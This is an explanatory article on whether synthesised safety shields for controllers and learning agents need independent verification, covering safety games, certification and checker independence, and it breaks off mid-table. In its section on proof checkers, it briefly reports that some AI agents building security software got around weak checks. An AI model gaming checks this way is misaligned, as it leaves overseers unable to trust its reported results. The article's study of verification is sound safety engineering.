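# Does a correct-by-construction safety shield still need independent verification, and how is it checked?

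## What a shield is and what "correct by construction" promises

A safety shield is a small component that sits between a controller and the system the controller operates. It checks every command before it takes effect, passes on harmless commands, and substitutes a permitted command for any that would break a stated safety rule. The controller may be a circuit, an ordinary program or a neural network trained by trial and error. Shields are used because the controller is usually too complicated for anyone to prove that it never does something dangerous.

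Engineers rarely write shields by hand. A program called a *synthesis tool* generates them from a formal statement of the rule, using an algorithm with a proof that every design it produces obeys the rule. Shields made this way are called *correct by construction*. Some people argue that checking the generated shield separately repeats work the proof has already done. Others argue that the proof is about an algorithm on paper, while the vehicle runs code on a chip.

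*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed the shield as an alternative to two methods that often fail on large designs. *Model checking* automatically searches all of a design's reachable states for a violation, and it can run out of time or memory. Synthesising the whole design requires a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the design is to build. A shield has to enforce only a few critical rules, whatever the design it guards, so it can even guard a bought-in component whose source code the buyer has never seen. The paper requires that the combined system always satisfy the rules, and that the shield change the controller's output only when necessary and as little as possible. The second requirement rules out trivial solutions, such as a traffic-light shield that always shows red to everyone.

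### Detecting and correcting

A *runtime monitor* also watches a system while it runs, but it only detects violations. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes such monitors as passive, in that they receive events, analyse them and flag violations. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, by Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), gives an example that shows the difference. A car with adaptive cruise control starts 95 metres behind another car travelling at a steady 50 km/h, and must stay more than 10 metres back. Its faulty controller orders too much acceleration, and without intervention the gap would fall below 10 metres. A monitor would report the breach when it happened. Sarwar and colleagues' corrective component blocks an order to accelerate after nine seconds, when the gap is still about 79 metres, and less than two seconds later inserts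 an order to slow down.

Monitors are useful where correction is impossible or isn't the goal. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied monitoring to recorded sessions of AI agents that call software tools. Because the sessions were already over, monitoring could only detect violations.

Bloem and colleagues' shield must correct a bad output in the same time step, without knowing what comes next. Older enforcement methods have more freedom because they can halt a program at the first violation or delay its actions until they turn out to be safe. Bloem and colleagues ruled out both options for hardware that must produce an output every clock cycle.

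The difference between detecting and correcting matters a great deal to anyone who has to check the component. A broken monitor misses violations or raises false alarms but leaves the controller's commands unchanged, whereas a broken shield can replace a safe command with a dangerous one.

### How the algorithm finds the safe moves

The synthesis tool starts from a *specification*, which formally states what must never happen, and an *environment model*, which formally describes how the world may respond to each command. The algorithm takes the model as true. The tool uses both to set up a *safety game* between two players on a map of possible states. One player, the shield, chooses commands. The other, the environment, chooses any response that the model permits. The shield wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state, however long it goes on and whatever the environment does. Treating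 wind and traffic as an opponent, even though they have no intent to cause accidents, is a way to get a guarantee that covers every behaviour in the model.

A state can look safe even though the system can no longer avoid becoming unsafe. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked but in great danger at speed. A shield must therefore keep the system within the *winning region*, the set of states from which the shield can keep it safe forever.

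The survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains how an algorithm finds this region by working backwards from accidents. Its example is a delivery drone on a grid of cells, with a southwest wind that may push it off course. The algorithm first marks the cells that contain buildings. Then it looks for cells where every available move could end in a marked cell, depending on how the environment responds. In one such cell the drone can fly north or east, and either way the wind may carry it into the same building. The algorithm marks that cell too, even though it contains no building. It repeats this search until it finds no new cells to mark. The search must end because the grid is finite, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the map. The cells that remain unmarked are the winning region.

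In any state of the winning region, the shield permits a move only if every response in the model keeps the system in that region. At least one such move always exists, since otherwise the algorithm would have marked the state. A system that starts inside the region and makes only permitted moves therefore stays inside it. If the starting state is outside the region, no shield exists, and the engineers have to relax the rule or change the system.

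This construction also forbids no more than it must. Cano and colleagues describe the least intrusive shield as one that disables an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017), a longer journal treatment of the 2015 work, similarly defines an output as wrong if the environment can then force a violation, even one many steps later.

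### The traffic-light shield

Bloem and colleagues illustrate the method with the lights where a highway crosses a farm road. A real controller for such a crossing may have timers, car sensors, pedestrian buttons and links to other junctions, and may be too complex to verify. Its interface is tiny, though. One input bit, p, is 1 when an emergency vehicle is near. Two output bits, h and f, set the highway light and the farm-road light, with 1 for green and 0 for red. The shield has to enforce three rules:

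1. The two lights are never green together.
2. When p = 1, both lights are red.
3. Green never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both lights are red.

Rules 1 and 2 concern only the present values of p, h and f, so a table of eight rows covers every case. If h' and f' are the lights that the shield actually shows, these two formulas do the whole job:

h' = (not p) and h

f' = (not p) and (not h) and f

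| p | h | f | Rule broken by the controller | h' | f' | Output changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | none | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | none | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | rule 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | rule 2 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | rule 2 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | rules 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The output changes only in the four forbidden rows. In one of them, where no emergency vehicle is near and the controller outputs two greens, the rules would allow green for the highway, the farm road or neither. The formulas give the highway the green, though the specification doesn't require that. The circuit that Bloem and colleagues' tool generated for these two rules has three logic gates and no memory.

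This scheme fails under rule 3. Suppose p = 0 and the controller asks for green on the highway and red on the farm road. If both lights were red a moment ago, the request is legal. If the farm road was green a moment ago, the request is illegal and the shield has to show two reds instead. The input bits are the same in both cases but the right output differs, so no table over p, h and f can work, and the shield has to store something about the past. The specification becomes a diagram with three safe states (highway green, both red, farm road green) and an error state that every forbidden step leads to. All three safe states belong to the winning region, because two reds are legal from any of them.

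Cano and colleagues have since proved that a shield for a rule about k + 1 consecutive states must store k of them. That means one state for a speed limit, two for an acceleration limit, and three for a jerk limit. Rule 3 is about pairs of consecutive outputs, so one stored output is enough.

The generated circuit is much larger than that suggests. For all three rules, the tool took a fraction of a second to produce a shield with 6 latches (one-bit memory cells) and 95 multiplexers, which a circuit optimiser then reduced to 5 latches and 41 gates. Five latches can hold 32 patterns, but the behaviour has only three distinct states, which two latches could encode. Bloem and colleagues note that most of the circuit's states are unreachable or duplicate one another. An engineer could check the three-gate shield by reading it, but even in this toy example, few people would want to check 41 gates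 and a redundant encoding that way.

Bloem and colleagues then attached the shield to a textbook traffic-light controller in which they had planted two bugs. In one, the controller switched the green light directly from the farm road to the highway if the last car left the farm road at a rare moment. In the other, an approaching emergency vehicle turned only the highway light red. The shield corrected each error by making both lights red for one step, then handed control back to the controller.

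Shields that satisfy the same specification can still differ in quality. Könighofer and colleagues compare two shields for a version of the crossing without the emergency input, both of which satisfy the specification at every step. The controller outputs two reds, then mistakenly two greens, then green on one road. The worse shield replaces the two greens with green on the other road. It must then override the controller's next output too, although that output is reasonable, because allowing it would switch green directly from one road to the other. The better shield replaces the two greens with two reds and needs no second correction.

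### Shields for learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it try actions and rewarding good results. Some of these actions may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to this setting and describes the shield as "a correct-by-construction reactive system". A reactive system is a machine that produces an output for each input.

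A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions to pick from, or after, by passing on a safe action and replacing an unsafe one. The same winning region determines the safe actions in both cases. A shield placed before the choice leaves the final decision to the agent, but the learning algorithm has to be able to accept a list of safe actions. The shorter version of the paper that Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2018 presents only the placement after the choice. That placement works even for an agent whose training has finished, and the agent need not know about the shield. However, the shield has to stay on permanently, since the agent may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield keeps replacing.

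The traffic light example needed almost no model of the world, but a water tank example in the same paper shows what a model contributes. The tank holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. After any switch, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The algorithm computes a shield that blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Nobody specified this limit by hand. It follows from the worst case, in which three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow adds 6 litres. From above 93 litres, that could take the tank past 99, the highest reading the formal rule accepts.

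The game used to build this shield has 602 states. Six stages of the valve rule times 100 water levels make 600, and the algorithm adds two more. One represents a violation of the rule. The other represents an observation that the model excludes, such as the water rising by 5 litres in a second, and the algorithm counts it as a win for the shield because, as Alshiekh and colleagues explain, the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the model. The tank may therefore overflow if somebody fits a wider inlet pipe, even though the theorem still holds.

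For many real systems, no shield can rule out accidents, so tools offer a weaker guarantee. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe a tool chain for this, built on their synthesis tool Tempest. They attribute the limited use of shielding in reinforcement learning so far mainly to a lack of convenient software. The user writes a probabilistic model, a safety property and a risk threshold, which in their sample code is a 5% risk of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. The tool computes the risk of each action in each state, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible from then on, and the shield blocks actions whose risk is above the threshold.

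Because of that assumption, when probabilities are involved, "correct" applies to each decision but not to the whole run. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with a 10% limit on risk over four steps, which an agent can respect only if it takes a certain risky action at most once. The shield permits the action at every step because the agent could still act cautiously afterwards. An agent that keeps taking it exceeds the limit, even though the shield works as designed.

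### Which links the proof covers

It takes several steps to get from a person's wish for a safe crossing to a lamp that turns red, and the proof of correctness covers only one of them.

| Link | At the crossing | Does the theorem cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| From intention to specification | "No collisions" becomes three rules about p, h and f | No |
| From the world to the environment model | One bit stands for the approach of an emergency vehicle | No; the algorithm takes the model as true |
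| From specification and model to a design, by the algorithm | Safety game, winning region, permitted moves | Yes |
| From the algorithm to the tool | A program that is meant to carry out the algorithm | No |
| From the design to code | A circuit description, after optimisation | No |
| From code to hardware | A chip, a sensor and wires to the lamps | No |

The theorem is about a mathematical object, the strategy that the algorithm defines. Bloem and colleagues' tool was a proof-of-concept Python program that relied on an external library for manipulating Boolean functions. A separate program shrank the circuit, and the tool could output the result in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. A bug in any of these could produce a shield that shows two greens, even though the theorem still holds. Bloem and colleagues apparently thought the finished shield was worth checking, since their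 tool could also run a model checker on it.

A shield for a learning agent also depends on handwritten code, because its table lists safe actions for each state of the model, while the agent receives raw observations. Users of the library by Pranger and Könighofer supply a Python function that converts each observation into a model state. If the function returns the wrong grid cell, the shield will permit moves that are safe in that cell but may be unsafe in the agent's actual position.

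NASA defines *verification* as showing that a product complies with its requirements, and *validation* as showing that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. Verifying the traffic-light shield means establishing that it never breaks the three rules, while validating it means asking whether these are the right rules. Rule 3, for instance, requires a step with both lights red but sets no minimum duration. One tick of the clock satisfies it, which may be too short for a lorry to clear the crossing. Verification cannot expose that flaw, because the shield follows the rule.

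Formal methods can also help a little with choosing the rules. *Tether* (2026) describes writing realistic policies for AI agents as tedious and error-prone. Its policy engine lets users prove that a policy satisfies simpler statements of what they meant, though someone still has to choose those statements.

*Independent verification* is a check of the shield that does not rely on the tool that produced it. It mainly concerns the links from algorithm to tool and from design to code. In the founding paper, Bloem and colleagues suggested that shields could simplify certification, because an engineer would have to certify only the shield, "or the synthesis procedure", instead of a complex design. They did not choose between the two. Certifying the procedure once covers every later shield, provided that the tool carries out the procedure. Certifying the shield itself must be repeated for each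 new one, but it requires no trust in the tool.

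## The case for relying on the construction alone

The organisers of the Reactive Synthesis Competition state this view most plainly. Their contest, founded in 2014, compares synthesis tools every year on a shared library of specifications. In *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*, Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2022) write that a synthesised system "does not need to be tested nor verified for correctness", because the method of construction already guarantees correctness. They give this as the reason synthesis could transform the design of reactive systems.

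Bloem, Egly and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications*, say that synthesis makes verification and debugging unnecessary if the specification captures the designers' intent correctly and completely. Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, call verification after synthesis "unnecessary in principle" for ltlsynt, the tool that won the 2025 competition. They still check its output, as the competition does.

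### The induction

In each step of the safety game, the environment picks an input i, the shield picks a command c, and a transition function T gives the next state from i, c and the current state x. The input i includes whatever the controller has just proposed, so the proof treats the controller as part of the shield's opponent, the environment. Let I be the set of starting states and P the set of safe states.

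Bloem, Egly and colleagues write the backward search for the winning region in this notation. A set F of candidate states starts out equal to P, and the algorithm repeats one step:

F := F ∩ Force(F)

Force(F) contains every state in which, for each input i, the shield has some command c that takes the system into F. When a round removes no states, F is the winning region W. From a state in W, the shield permits exactly the commands that keep the system in W.

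Safety follows from three properties of W:

- **I ⊆ W.** The algorithm checks this before it returns a result.
- **W ⊆ Force(W).** The last round removed nothing, so in every state of W and for every input, the shield has at least one command that keeps the system in W.
- **W ⊆ P.** F begins as P and only shrinks.

The starting state is in W by the first property. If the state after n steps is in W, a permitted command exists by the second property, and the state after n + 1 steps is in W too. Every state of every run is therefore in W, and every state in W is safe by the third property.

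A three-state example from Bloem and colleagues illustrates the algorithm. States r0 and r1 are safe, and the third state is unsafe. In r0, the system stays put if the output equals the input and moves to r1 if it differs. In r1, the input alone decides whether the system becomes unsafe. F starts as the set of safe states, {r0, r1}. The first round removes r1, because the environment can choose the input that makes the system unsafe and no output can prevent this. The second round removes nothing, because in r0 the shield can always copy the input. W is therefore {r0}, and the shield has to correct a wrong output in r0, one step before the system could become unsafe.

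The conclusion covers runs of any length and every sequence of inputs, which no finite set of tests can do. It also covers every controller, including one retrained or replaced after the shield is finished. Bloem and colleagues consider this robustness to design changes attractive for certification.

It also depends on several premises:

- The real system starts in I, and each of its steps agrees with T.
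- P contains no state that people would consider unsafe.
- T gives exactly one next state for each combination of x, i and c.
- The shield knows the current state and input when it chooses.
- The circuit or program that makes the choice picks only permitted commands.

A careless model can violate the premise about T. Suppose wind can push a drone into either of two cells after the same input and command. The formula that defines Force requires only that some next state lie in F, so it would accept the command even if the other cell were outside F. The modeller has to include the wind in i, because the shield must have a safe command for every value of i.

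Bloem and colleagues' method also lets engineers assume that the controller already obeys some of the rules, which the tool uses to build a smaller shield. If the controller then breaks one of those rules, the shield may behave arbitrarily from that point on without contradicting the theorem. Bloem and colleagues did not use this option in their experiments.

The same induction can cover the guarantee of minimal interference, since the designer can treat unnecessary interference as an unsafe state of the game. In Bloem and colleagues' version, the shield may change outputs for at most k consecutive steps after a violation becomes unavoidable. If the controller errs again during that recovery, the shield may enter a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its changes. The guarantee of minimal interference, unlike the guarantee of safety, therefore assumes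 that errors are rare.

### Practical arguments

People can often review the specification when they could not review the circuit. Bloem and colleagues generated shields for ten common specification patterns. One pattern requires that after a signal q, a signal p must follow within a set number of steps and before a signal r. Raising the limit from 12 steps to 16 increases the specification from 14 states to 18 and the shield from 2,901 gates to 13,140.

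A short specification can still be wrong. *Natural Synthesis* (2026), which tests whether AI models can design circuits from specifications, describes formal specifications as notoriously difficult to write by hand. The argument for shields is only that a few critical rules are easier to get right than a complete description of the design.

One proof also covers every shield that the algorithm produces, because the induction above does not depend on the application, whether traffic lights or water tanks. Many people have had reason to look for mistakes in the underlying mathematics, too. Jacobs and colleagues count about sixty years of theory behind current synthesis algorithms.

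A second check against the same specification would miss any error in that specification, such as the lack of a minimum duration in the traffic-light rules. It would, however, catch a shield that violates a correct specification because of a bug in the tool that built it.

Checking can also take longer than synthesis. Egolf and colleagues obtained 396 circuits from ltlsynt, which took 4.6 seconds on average to generate each one. The model checker confirmed 354 of them and timed out after ten minutes on each of the other 42. Those who rely on the construction can fairly point out that the completed checks found no errors, and that for the circuits that timed out, the proof about the algorithm was the best guarantee available.

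They conclude that effort should go into the specification. *Natural Synthesis* describes the appeal of synthesis similarly, saying that designers can concentrate on what a system should do and let the tool work out how. This argument is most convincing when a check takes skilled labour or fails to finish. For a shield as small as the one at the crossing, an automatic check takes hardly any time away from reviewing the rules.

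### Certifying the shield or the procedure

Bloem and colleagues suggest that engineers certify either the shield or the synthesis procedure. This position lies between the two camps because it accepts that some verification is necessary.

Relying on the procedure means showing that the tool is correct instead of the shield, and the tool is larger than most shields. Bloem and colleagues' procedure builds one automaton to detect the controller's violations, another to track the rules that the controller is assumed to obey, and a third to record whether the shield changed the output. It combines these with the specification into a game and solves the game. A certifier would have to show that the code for each construction is correct, and that the library of Boolean functions, the circuit optimiser and the code that writes the Verilog file are correct too.

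Errors can enter even after the program has solved the game correctly. The standard way to turn a winning strategy into a circuit, which Bloem, Egly and colleagues describe, computes a formula for one output bit at a time. At the crossing, with no emergency vehicle near and only the rule against two greens, the strategy allows green for the highway, green for the farm road, or neither, so each bit considered alone may be 1. After fixing the formula for the highway light, the method must narrow the strategy to moves that agree with it before computing the formula for the farm road light. A program that omitted the line of code for this step could show two greens even though its winning region and strategy were correct.

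Competitive tools are also more complicated than the textbook algorithm. Bloem, Egly and colleagues' own tool, Demiurge, passes logical queries to external solvers, exploits the fact that some states are unreachable, and runs several methods in parallel threads that exchange information. The team proves core algorithms correct on paper, but a proof of the tool would also have to cover the optimised code and the solvers. That proof would need updating as the tool changed. SemML, the runner-up in the 2025 competition, which uses machine learning to guide its search, had a successor by April 2026, described in *SemML 2.0* (2026).

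### Proving a synthesis tool once

Researchers have proved parts of this chain with proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof. Van Hulst, Reniers and Fokkink (2014), in *Maximally Permissive Controlled System Synthesis for Modal Logic*, used one called Coq to verify a method for synthesising controllers. They proved that the result satisfies the requirement, removes as little behaviour as possible, and never forbids an event that the controller cannot control. Without that last property, a method could rule out a drone crash by forbidding the wind, which no controller can do. The proof covers the method as a mathematical construction and does not show that any particular program implements it correctly.

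More recent proofs cover other algorithms. *Galois Energy Games* (2025) includes a proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, that an algorithm for games with resource budgets terminates with the right answer. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) verified an implementation of interval iteration, including its rounding arithmetic, in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*. Interval iteration computes bounds on probabilities in models that combine choice and chance. A shield with a risk threshold relies on this kind of calculation.

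AI has begun to write such proofs. In *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries*, Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) proved exactly which patterns of message loss allow an algorithm to solve the synthesis problem for two processes communicating over unreliable links. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a key impossibility proof after weeks of discussion between the researchers and several models. AI agents later translated the paper's proofs into the proof assistant Lean. One agent wrote the translation, and another checked that the Lean statements matched the prose.

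That work includes a verified version of *determinisation*, which converts an automaton with several possible next states into one with a single next state for each input. This is useful well beyond the paper, because many tools that synthesise from temporal logic, a language for rules about time, need this intricate step. But Bollig and colleagues proved theorems about synthesis, and they do not claim that their procedure yields finite-state implementations, which a hardware shield would need. None of these projects proves a shield tool correct from specification file to finished circuit.

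Formal verification is becoming easier to attempt because AI can now write some of the proofs. Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, evaluated Aria, which uses a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 to write proofs. Aria proved all 318 theorems in reglang, a Coq library about the languages that finite automata recognise. Earlier provers based on language models had proved barely one in eight. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes AI-written proofs for a compiler.

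Even if proving a synthesis tool correct takes little effort, someone must still review the tool's specification as well as the shield's. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) concerns an algorithm that learns an automaton from answers to queries about it. When the project began, language models invented lemmas and left gaps in proofs, so the researchers wrote the core themselves. In a later revision, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5.5 added the end-to-end theorems, including the correctness theorem. Lean checks every proof, but a person must still judge whether the theorem statements express the intended properties.

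A checker may be easier to prove correct than the tool whose output it checks. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents build verified checkers for unverified logic solvers. A solver must supply evidence for its answer, which the checker accepts or rejects. This approach suits safety games well. A synthesis tool could output W along with the shield. Regardless of how the tool found W, a checker could then test that W contains the starting states, that it contains only safe states, and that every command the shield issues from a state in W keeps the system in W.

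Even so, verification relies on a *trusted base*, the tools and assumptions that must be right for its result to hold. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* points out that in a related system, Lean's small core program checks the agents' proofs, but some proof steps run as compiled code, so part of the result depends on Lean's compiler. The agents also need watching, because earlier work on AI-generated security software reported that some agents got around weak checks.

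*Natural Synthesis* describes the circuits from its new kind of synthesis tool as "not correct by construction". A reasoning model writes a circuit, a model checker tests it against the specification, and the reasoning model uses any counterexample to repair the circuit. The correctness guarantee comes entirely from the model checker. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of the 1,586 problems in the 2025 competition without repair and 1,467 with up to two rounds of repair, while ltlsynt solved 1,297. An engineer who wants the method that solves the most problems therefore has to verify every shield it produces.

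## The case for verifying the shield independently

Engineers who build monitors for aircraft want a separate check even when a tool's algorithm comes with a proof. Most of their work concerns runtime monitors, but many of these trigger a recovery action, so the reasoning largely carries over to shields. *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* (Goodloe, 2016) draws on experience at NASA to argue that monitoring can protect systems too complex to verify, provided people have grounds to trust the monitor. *Towards Certified Runtime Verification* (Blech, Falcone and Becker, 2012) pointed out that nobody had verified the monitoring components then in use and that they might contain errors.

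### The last-defence argument

The argument has five steps:

1. The shield is the last defence. If it passes an unsafe command, nothing behind it will stop that command.
2. The safety case, which is the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use, rests on the shield because nobody can show that the controller is safe.
3. A fault in the shield therefore removes the protection, perhaps without anyone noticing until the controller errs.
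4. The synthesis theorem is about an algorithm, but the vehicle runs code or a circuit that a particular tool produced.
5. That code or circuit therefore needs evidence of its own.

Laurent, Goodloe and Pike (2015), in *Assuring the Guardians*, call monitoring the last line of defence, and expect monitors to become as error-prone as the systems they watch once they check more complex properties. But some systems have more than one defence, such as the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, which has two channels that can each shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, while the other is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, started from this design to calculate how much safety a simple component can add to a complex one.

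For a controller with a monitor, they show that the rate of undetected violations is at most

f × p

where f is the rate at which the controller breaks the rule and p is the probability that the monitor has any fault that could make it miss a violation. If the controller breaks the rule once in 1,000 hours and p is one in 1,000, the bound is one undetected violation per million hours. The whole improvement over the bare controller comes from p, which is why the safety case depends so heavily on the shield.

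Littlewood and Rushby accept synthesis from a formal specification as an alternative to formally analysing the monitor. In their terms, the correctness theorem is a good reason to assign a low value to p, the probability that the monitor is imperfect. But p also has to include the chance of a bug in the synthesis tool, the optimiser or the compiler.

Such bugs do occur. Goodloe's group works on Copilot, a tool that turns specifications into monitors written in C. The group generated random specifications and compared each compiled monitor with a small interpreter for the same language, which exposed several bugs early in development. An analysis tool later found a division by zero, caused by a variable the developers had initialised to zero. Shield tools also have gaps between the algorithm and the finished component. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool that does not sample random behaviour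 systematically. A separate program then compresses its shields for embedded devices.

The fifth step supports less than it may seem to, because evidence could also come from qualifying the synthesis tool, which aviation standards provide for. Proving each shield separately can also take a lot of work. Blech and colleagues proved their monitors correct in Coq and extracted executable code, but this approach requires a new manual proof for every property, as Schneider, Basin and colleagues (2019) note in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*.

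### Requirements for high-assurance monitoring

Laurent and colleagues set three requirements for monitoring ultra-critical systems. Developers must provide evidence that the monitor enforces the safety guarantees, support verification of its specification, and ensure that the generated code implements that specification. Goodloe's later list has eleven entries. The table applies them to the traffic-light shield.

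| Requirement | At the crossing | What synthesis contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Derive the specification from requirements that experts have validated | Traffic engineers confirm the three rules | Nothing |
| State the property precisely in logic | Someone defines when an emergency vehicle is "near" | The tool accepts only formal input |
| Make sure the needed data is observable | A detector sets p correctly and in time | Nothing; the proof assumes it |
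| Trace the code back to the requirements | Someone links 41 gates to three rules | Little; optimisation obscures the link |
| Isolate the monitor from the controller's failures | The shield keeps working when the controller crashes | Nothing |
| Do no harm to the system | The shield adds no delay that upsets the controller | Minimal interference, but no guarantee about timing |
| Verify the specification | Someone proves that the rules let each road have a green light | The tool reports rules that no shield can enforce |
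| Show that the code implements the specification | The chip never shows two greens | A proof about the algorithm only |
| Respond safely from every state | Two reds are legal from any safe state | A guarantee, if the model is right |
| Act early enough | The shield prevents the first illegal step | A guarantee, if the model is right |
| Add no security weaknesses | Nobody can fake an emergency signal | Nothing |

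Synthesis does best on two problems that are especially hard for people who build monitors by hand. Goodloe warns that a safe recovery procedure may be as hard to build as the autonomous system it protects, and describes timely prediction as an open research problem. The winning region solves both problems in the design, because the shield acts before an accident becomes unavoidable and always has a safe command available.

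Other requirements have little to do with the algorithm. Goodloe reports that observability problems often delay projects and sometimes stop them, for example when closed hardware hides data that the specification mentions. An attacker may also exploit a correct response. Under rule 2, anyone who can fake the emergency signal can hold all traffic at red.

### When the shield itself causes the harm

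A faulty shield can turn a safe command into a dangerous one, and at the crossing a single misplaced inverter can cause this. Suppose the circuit optimiser inverts the shield's output for the farm road. When an emergency vehicle approaches and the controller correctly commands two reds, the shield gives the farm road a green. When the controller commands green for the highway and red for the farm road, the shield gives both roads a green. A monitor with the same fault would give wrong alarms, but the lamps would still follow the controller.

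Littlewood and Rushby separate failures of omission, where the monitor misses a violation, from failures of commission, where it acts without cause. An omission does damage only if the controller also fails, so a one-in-1,000 chance of a relevant fault may be good enough. Unwarranted action can do damage even when the controller works correctly, so if the consequences could be serious, they suggest that the chance of such a fault should be more like one in a million. Extensive failure-free testing can justify a less strict figure by showing that even a faulty monitor would rarely act wrongly.

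The harm from a false alarm depends on the action it triggers. Dauer, Finkbeiner and Schirmer (2021), in *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, consider a drone whose monitor can brake during take-off, open a parachute in cruise flight or abort a landing. Opening the parachute during a landing approach would be dangerous. In 1997, the crew of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor wrongly detected a data link failure and triggered a reset, which blanked the cockpit displays for a while. The monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified, so verifying it against its specification would not have prevented the incident.

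Software with direct control can do more damage. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes a 2008 Qantas flight on which one of three sensor units sent false readings of the angle between the wing and the airflow. In response, the flight control computers pitched the cruising aircraft nose-down, injuring at least 119 of the 315 people on board. A shield that acts on a false reading can issue a harmful command in the same way, although these computers were not a shield.

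Tests of a shield must look for unnecessary changes as well as missed violations. *Test4Enforcers* (Guzman, Riganelli and colleagues, 2020) generates tests that run an Android app with and without its corrective component and compare the results. In its example, the component releases the phone's camera when an app pauses, as the rule requires, but does not reacquire it when the app resumes. Correct components can also interfere with one another, and *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (2017) found that this happens easily with enforcers for different Android resources. A car could have a similar problem if one shield required hard braking for an obstacle ahead and another prevented it because of a lorry behind.

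### Who verifies the verifier?

One objection is that the checker may contain bugs too, and so may whatever checks the checker. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) quotes the Latin question about who will guard the guards. Goodloe's group faced this problem in practice when, after proving that a monitor's C code was correct, they still had to trust the compiler. A verified compiler existed, but it did not support many of the processors they used.

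The main reply is that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. The synthesis tool has to search for safe commands, whereas a finished shield has already chosen them. If s(x, i) is the shield's command in state x on input i, the checker can test whether the shield keeps the system in the winning region W by asking a logic solver for a counterexample:

a state x in W and an input i for which T(x, i, s(x, i)) is outside W

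In the three-state example, where the shield keeps the system in r0 by copying the input, the solver finds no counterexample. If a bug made the shield always output 0, the solver would return the input 1 as a counterexample.

Copilot's model checker uses a related method called *k-induction*. It tries to prove that a property holds for the first k steps, and that whenever it holds for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next one. Laurent and colleagues give the example of a counter that starts at 1 and rises by 1 each time. The counter never equals 0, but their provers cannot show this directly, because a counter at −1 also differs from 0 and its next value is 0. The proof succeeds once the engineer supplies the stronger claim that the counter is always positive.

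"The state is safe" is too weak in the same way, because r1 is safe but can lead straight to the unsafe state. The proof needs a stronger claim, W. A synthesis tool that outputs W saves the checker most of the work, while a model checker that receives only the circuit has to find such a claim itself. That may be one reason Egolf and colleagues' checker timed out on 42 circuits.

The chain of checkers can end at a component small enough for people to inspect. Schneider and colleagues note that proof assistants check every proof with a small, well-understood kernel. The kernel could still have a bug, but a faulty shield would pass verification only if that bug happened to hide the synthesis tool's error.

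Using different tools makes this coincidence less likely, but multiplying the tools' failure rates does not give its probability. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments showing that separately developed programs do not fail independently, because some cases are hard for all of them. Their formula, f × p, avoids this problem because whether a monitor contains a fault does not vary from one situation to the next.

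How engineers combine the tools also matters. Copilot can run two provers and return the more precise answer, so if one wrongly reports that a property is valid and the other cannot decide, the engineer sees "valid". Combining provers this way settles more properties, but it adds trust only when both reach the same answer.

### Degrees of independence

Another objection is that many supposedly independent checks share a parser, a specification or a model with the synthesis tool. A fault in a shared part, called a *common-cause fault*, can both produce a wrong shield and let it pass the check. For example, Copilot's two provers share a translation step that replaces fixed-size integers with unbounded ones. Both can therefore confirm that a counter is always positive, although an 8-bit counter goes from 255 back to 0.

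A check can be useful even when it shares a good deal with the tool it checks. Schneider and colleagues built VeriMon, a monitor with a machine-checked proof, and compared it with MonPoly, an established monitor, on thousands of random formulas. They found two errors in MonPoly, one of them in heavily optimised code. However, VeriMon used MonPoly's parser, so a parsing error could have given both monitors the same wrong formula. A comparison with DejaVu, a separately developed monitor, revealed some formulas that DejaVu could not parse and others that it interpreted differently.

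The degree of independence depends on what the check shares with the synthesis tool:

| Degree | What the check shares | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tool, run again | Everything | One-off computing errors | Every repeatable bug |
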